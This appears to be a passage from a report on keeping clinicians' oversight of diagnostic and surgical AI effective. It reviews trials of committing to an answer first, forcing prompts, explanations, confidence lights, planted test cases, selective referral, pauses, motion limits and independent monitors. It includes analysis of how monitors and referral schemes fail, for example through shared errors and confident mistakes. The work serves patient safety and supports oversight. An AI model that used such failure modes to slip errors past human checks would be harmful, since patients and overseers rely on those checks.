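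Many US doctors want more oversight of AI. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, 47% ranked increased oversight first among regulatory steps that would raise their trust in AI. The sample covered doctors generally, not only surgeons, and the question measured trust rather than how well they would catch a machine's errors. The share using AI at work had risen from 38% to 66% in a year, which means many were already relying on tools they thought needed closer supervision.

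## Tests of ways to keep the human check working

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to make effective oversight possible but leaves them to work out how. Researchers have tested ways to meet most of the conditions for an effective check. Many of these studies emphasize how often people resisted wrong advice, but the most useful ones also count how often people rejected correct advice.

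### Committing to an answer first

The simplest way to keep the machine's answer from influencing where a clinician looks is to have her record her own answer before she sees the machine's. She then has to examine the whole case, and any disagreement shows her where to look again.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either seeing the model's answer first or committing to their own answer first. Those who saw the model's answer first scored 85% on average and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps in care, however, those who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Physicians using ordinary reference sources scored 75%, and the model alone scored between 87% and 90%.

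The researchers planted no errors, and the model was better than the physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence about catching errors, but it suggests that committing to an answer first can lower physicians' scores when the model is better than they are.

The study also found that physicians' answers could influence the model's. Physicians in the commit-first group pasted their own answers into the model together with the case. In 48% of the sampled cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list, which was meant to be independent, compared with 3% when the model had not seen the physician's answer. Explicitly instructing the model to analyse the case independently first did not prevent this. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the model produce its answer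 before it receives the clinician's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first seems to make people stick to their own view in general, as it may have done with the ultrasound operators in Copenhagen.

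A variant shows the machine's answer only when it contradicts the person's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this on people comparing photographs of faces. When the advice was wrong, participants had first chosen the right answer themselves in 74% of cases and kept it in 84% of those, so they rejected about 62% of the wrong advice. When the advice was right, they had first disagreed with it in about 11% of cases and refused to switch in 41% of those, so they wrongly overrode about 4% of the right advice. At these rates, their final answers would be more accurate than the machine's if the machine were wrong in more than about 6.5% of cases. If they had always kept their first answers, that threshold would have been about 12.5%. Seeing the advice therefore made them a better check on a machine that is rarely wrong, even though it led them to abandon some right answers.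 But their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the advice in every case.

Asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's adds little time. In the physicians' trial, it added about a minute to a case that took over ten, and that difference could be due to chance. It may also reassure patients. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation disliked a doctor's use of diagnostic AI, but not if the doctor had formed her own judgement first. In robotic surgery, a surgeon approving a plan could mark the duct she would cut before the robot displays its choice, but this approach has no obvious use once the instrument is moving.

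### Prompts that force reflection

Committing first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision and make a person think it through. Others include checklists and a compulsory delay. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

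| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the averages, participants' success when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing functions, so there is no reason here to prefer having people commit to an answer first over a simple delay.

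Participants found the forcing functions more complex to use. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the forcing functions. Hospitals might therefore struggle to keep them switched on, and the clinicians who need them most may benefit least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance.

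The participants were paid online workers choosing ingredients, not clinicians. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging, at least for teaching people to prompt themselves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial in which Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found that cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce bias in diagnosis. The researchers had taught the strategies to medical students in advance, and students can forget a lesson more easily than they can skip a compulsory step on the screen.

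### Explanations and confidence displays

If a machine's output comes with an explanation, an overseer might catch errors by finding flaws in the explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse.

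*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the more rigorous experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. It rose to 88.5% when the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction were also highlighted, but this further gain could easily be due to chance.

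Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting helps clinicians when a model makes an obvious mistake, which is when it should be most useful. They showed clinicians deliberately biased AI models for diagnosing hospital patients. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a small difference that could be due to chance. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly showed a model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians mostly failed to act on this evidence.

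Some explanations increase reliance on wrong advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to read 20 cases without help or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Gain over no advice (percentage points) | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 25–31% |
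| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. The paper concludes that this format helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the last column offers little support for that, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis.

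The result for the list of five diagnoses raises doubts about the FDA's 2022 guidance, which preferred a list of options to a single recommendation. Radiologists may have taken a ranked list, with reasons for each item, as a sign that the model had already evaluated the alternatives.

Confidence displays have done better in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

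Three language models from different families supplied the traffic-light rating, so it was a second opinion on the first model's answer. That worked here because the researchers had planted the errors, and other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green and the physician will have more reason to accept the wrong answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped.

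### Planted test cases

Planting test cases is a remedy for the inattention that sets in when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in simulated luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

Airports make threats seem less rare by using software that occasionally adds a gun or a knife to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether she caught it, and her supervisors can use the results to decide who needs more training. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Much of the improvement came from people being more willing to report a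 target, so false alarms rose too. Airports publish few detection rates, so it is hard to say how much planted images help in practice.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) that a hospital can plant cases too. Over nine months, they slipped 50 old mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's ordinary work. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. The planted cases were too few to keep anyone alert, but they let the researchers measure vigilance at work, which a laboratory study could not have done.

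To test human oversight of a machine, a hospital would have to plant machine errors. It could take an old scan with a confirmed bleed, remove the software's mark and put the scan in the queue. If it planted 20 errors per 1,000 scans, the hospital could see how radiologists handle 50 errors within about 2,500 scans, even if the software rarely fails. The planted scans would add 2% to the reading workload, and the hospital must make sure that none of them reaches a patient's record or delays an urgent case.

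As in laboratory experiments, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Nobody can plant an error in a live operation, so a surgical team would have to use a simulator, where everyone expects something to go wrong.

Another option is to show people the machine's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 participants who managed a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced failures in training checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

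### Referring only the uncertain cases

A hospital can also save the overseer's attention for the cases where she is most likely to help. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) designed CoDoC, a system that selects these cases, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. CoDoC is trained on past cases, using the diagnostic program's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each. It learns the scores at which the program tends to be more accurate than the clinician. It then accepts the program's answer in cases with those scores and refers the rest to a clinician.

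On UK mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' work by 66%. These figures come from decisions radiologists had already made in ordinary practice. Nobody has shown that radiologists would read as well if their queue contained only difficult cases, although more errors in the queue should at least make them more watchful.

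Referral depends on the machine having low confidence when it is wrong. The overseer in the earlier examples catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs. In this example, the machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and the hospital refers the 100 cases in which the machine is least confident.

| | Machine usually unsure when wrong | Machine usually confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|
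| Errors among the 100 referred cases | 15 | 3 |
| Errors among the other 900, which nobody checks | 5 | 17 |
| Referred errors the overseer misses | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Errors her wrongful overrides add | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Total errors | 12.3 | 22.5 |

With the confident machine, the hospital has more errors than it would with no overseer. Even a perfect overseer would leave 17 errors uncorrected, because she never sees them. Auditing a random 5% of the unreferred cases would find about one of those errors in every 1,000 cases, so the hospital might take a long time to discover the problem. A new scanner or a different patient population can cause this kind of failure, because the program may still report high confidence on images unlike those it learned from.

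German breast screening has used a more cautious design in routine work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women. The software labelled more than half of the examinations it processed as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. The alert helped find about 200 cancers. Because it came after the radiologist had reached her own conclusion, it gave her no reason to skip the search. However, the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the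 analysis could not fully correct for.

### Limits, pauses and independent monitors

Where a surgeon has no time to react, engineers can limit where an instrument may go, as Mako's boundary does for a bone saw. The best evidence that such boundaries work comes from a similar robot, the Acrobot, which Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006) tested in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*. The leg's alignment was within two degrees of the plan in all 13 knees operated on with the robot, compared with 6 of 15 operated on conventionally.

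The trial measured accuracy, not injuries, and planning software contributed to the result. It also involved bone, which keeps its shape. A boundary around a bile duct would have to move whenever the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder. A misplaced boundary could block a safe movement or allow a dangerous one. The strongest evidence that a hard limit can prevent deaths still comes from the Therac-20's interlocks.

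A pause before an irreversible step gives the overseer time to check it. Stopping SRT-H for five seconds before each of its six clips and two cuts would add 40 seconds to the operation. But a surgeon who has to confirm eight steps in every operation may soon confirm them automatically, as the Therac-25's operators did when they pressed "P". Surgeons can often remove a misplaced clip, so it may be better to pause only before the two cuts. That would add ten seconds, and with fewer steps to confirm, the surgeon might be less likely to do it out of habit.

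No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of such pauses in a surgical robot. STAR stopped after every stitch, but nobody tested it without the stops. The closest evidence comes from the surgical checklist, which requires the whole team to stop before the first incision. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found that the rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% after Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit of requiring a pause depends on what people do during it.

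An independent monitor is a second system that watches the robot and stops it if something looks wrong. Suppose a robot heads for the wrong tube in 20 of 1,000 operations. If the monitor stops 90% of these movements, two would get through. But if the anatomy misleads both systems in the same way in half of the 20 operations, the monitor would miss those 10 and one of the other 10, so 11 would get through. Knight and Leveson (1986) found that such overlap is common in software. They tested 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

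A monitor that analyses the same camera image as the robot is therefore a weak safeguard, even if another company built it. A monitor that located the bile duct with a fluorescent dye would provide separate evidence. Surgeons already use such dyes, but no trial in patients appears to have tested an independent monitor on a robot that cuts by itself. False alarms are the main drawback, because every unnecessary stop prolongs the operation and gives the surgeon a reason to switch the monitor off.

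### Keeping skills in use

Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees must diagnose a patient and plan treatment without AI. They then see the AI's recommendation and must explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, propose that surgeons also use simulators to practise handling lost navigation, incorrect prompts, failed devices and emergency conversions to open surgery. Both proposals are based on general principles of training, and neither paper reports a trial. Velicki and colleagues add that no one has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in cardiac surgery.

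Simulators teach surgical skills. Seymour and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to ordinary training with or without simulator practice. Those who practised on the simulator dissected the gallbladder 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors. The trial tested beginners learning a skill, so it doesn't show how much practice an experienced surgeon needs to keep one.

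Vaishya and Vaish point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has repeatedly urged airlines to maintain pilots' manual flying skills. But in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for checking that airline pilots kept these skills or could monitor the automation well.

The content of the practice matters too. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots handled stalls, wind shear and engine failures well when these came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were much more varied and often poor when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable, varied scenarios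 coped better with a later surprise than those who had practised with predictable ones. A surgeon who rehearses the same robot failure at a known hour every year may therefore pass her recertification without being ready for a real failure.

No published trial appears to have compared clinicians who regularly do some of their work without AI with colleagues who always use it. Doctors at the Polish colonoscopy centres happened to get similar practice, because they still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. If their skills did decline, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. They may have needed feedback on what they were missing.

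Scheduled unaided work also puts some patients at a disadvantage. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, as the pooled trials suggest, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would leave about eight more patients in every 1,000 with an undetected adenoma. A radiologist can avoid this by reading each scan unaided before turning the software on, so committing first also keeps her in practice. Surgeons have no equivalent, because it would be wrong to open a patient's abdomen only to maintain the surgeon's skill. They have to do that practice on simulators, animals or donated bodies.

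### Remedies and a better machine

Most methods of protecting human judgement have been tested only outside routine care, on written cases, stored images or online tasks. They also tend to become less useful as the machine becomes more accurate than the overseer. Suppose a radiologist answers 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly and her errors are independent of the machine's. When they disagree, she is right 69% of the time if the machine is 80% accurate, but only 16% of the time if it is 98% accurate. Recording her answer before seeing the machine's would still draw her attention to each disagreement, but she would usually do best to accept the machine's answer.

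| Remedy | Strongest test so far | When the machine is better than the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Committing first, forcing prompts | Randomised trials on written cases or online tasks | Weaker, because more of her objections are wrong |
| Explanations | Randomised experiments on images and written cases | Weaker, unless she can check the reasoning more easily than the answer |
| Planted test cases | Routine use in airports; measurement in one breast clinic | Keep her attentive, but cannot help with errors she is unable to recognise |
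| Selective referral | Past UK mammograms; a related design in German screening | Weaker, because fewer cases are worth referring |
| Pauses | Surgical checklists, with mixed results | Still give her time, but she has to know what to do with it |
| Motion limits | A small randomised trial in knee surgery | Still work if the boundary is in the right place |
| Independent monitor that stops the machine | No trial in patients | Still works on errors the two systems do not share |
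| Unaided practice | Flight simulators; no trial of schedules for clinicians | Preserves her skill but does not raise it to the machine's level |

Only the motion limit and the automatic monitor work without the overseer's judgement during the operation, and they can stop only dangers that somebody foresaw. An engineer has to decide which movements to forbid, and before each operation someone has to confirm that the boundary matches the patient's anatomy. A surgeon can make that check while the instruments aren't moving. If she has doubts, she can ask a colleague or repeat the scan.
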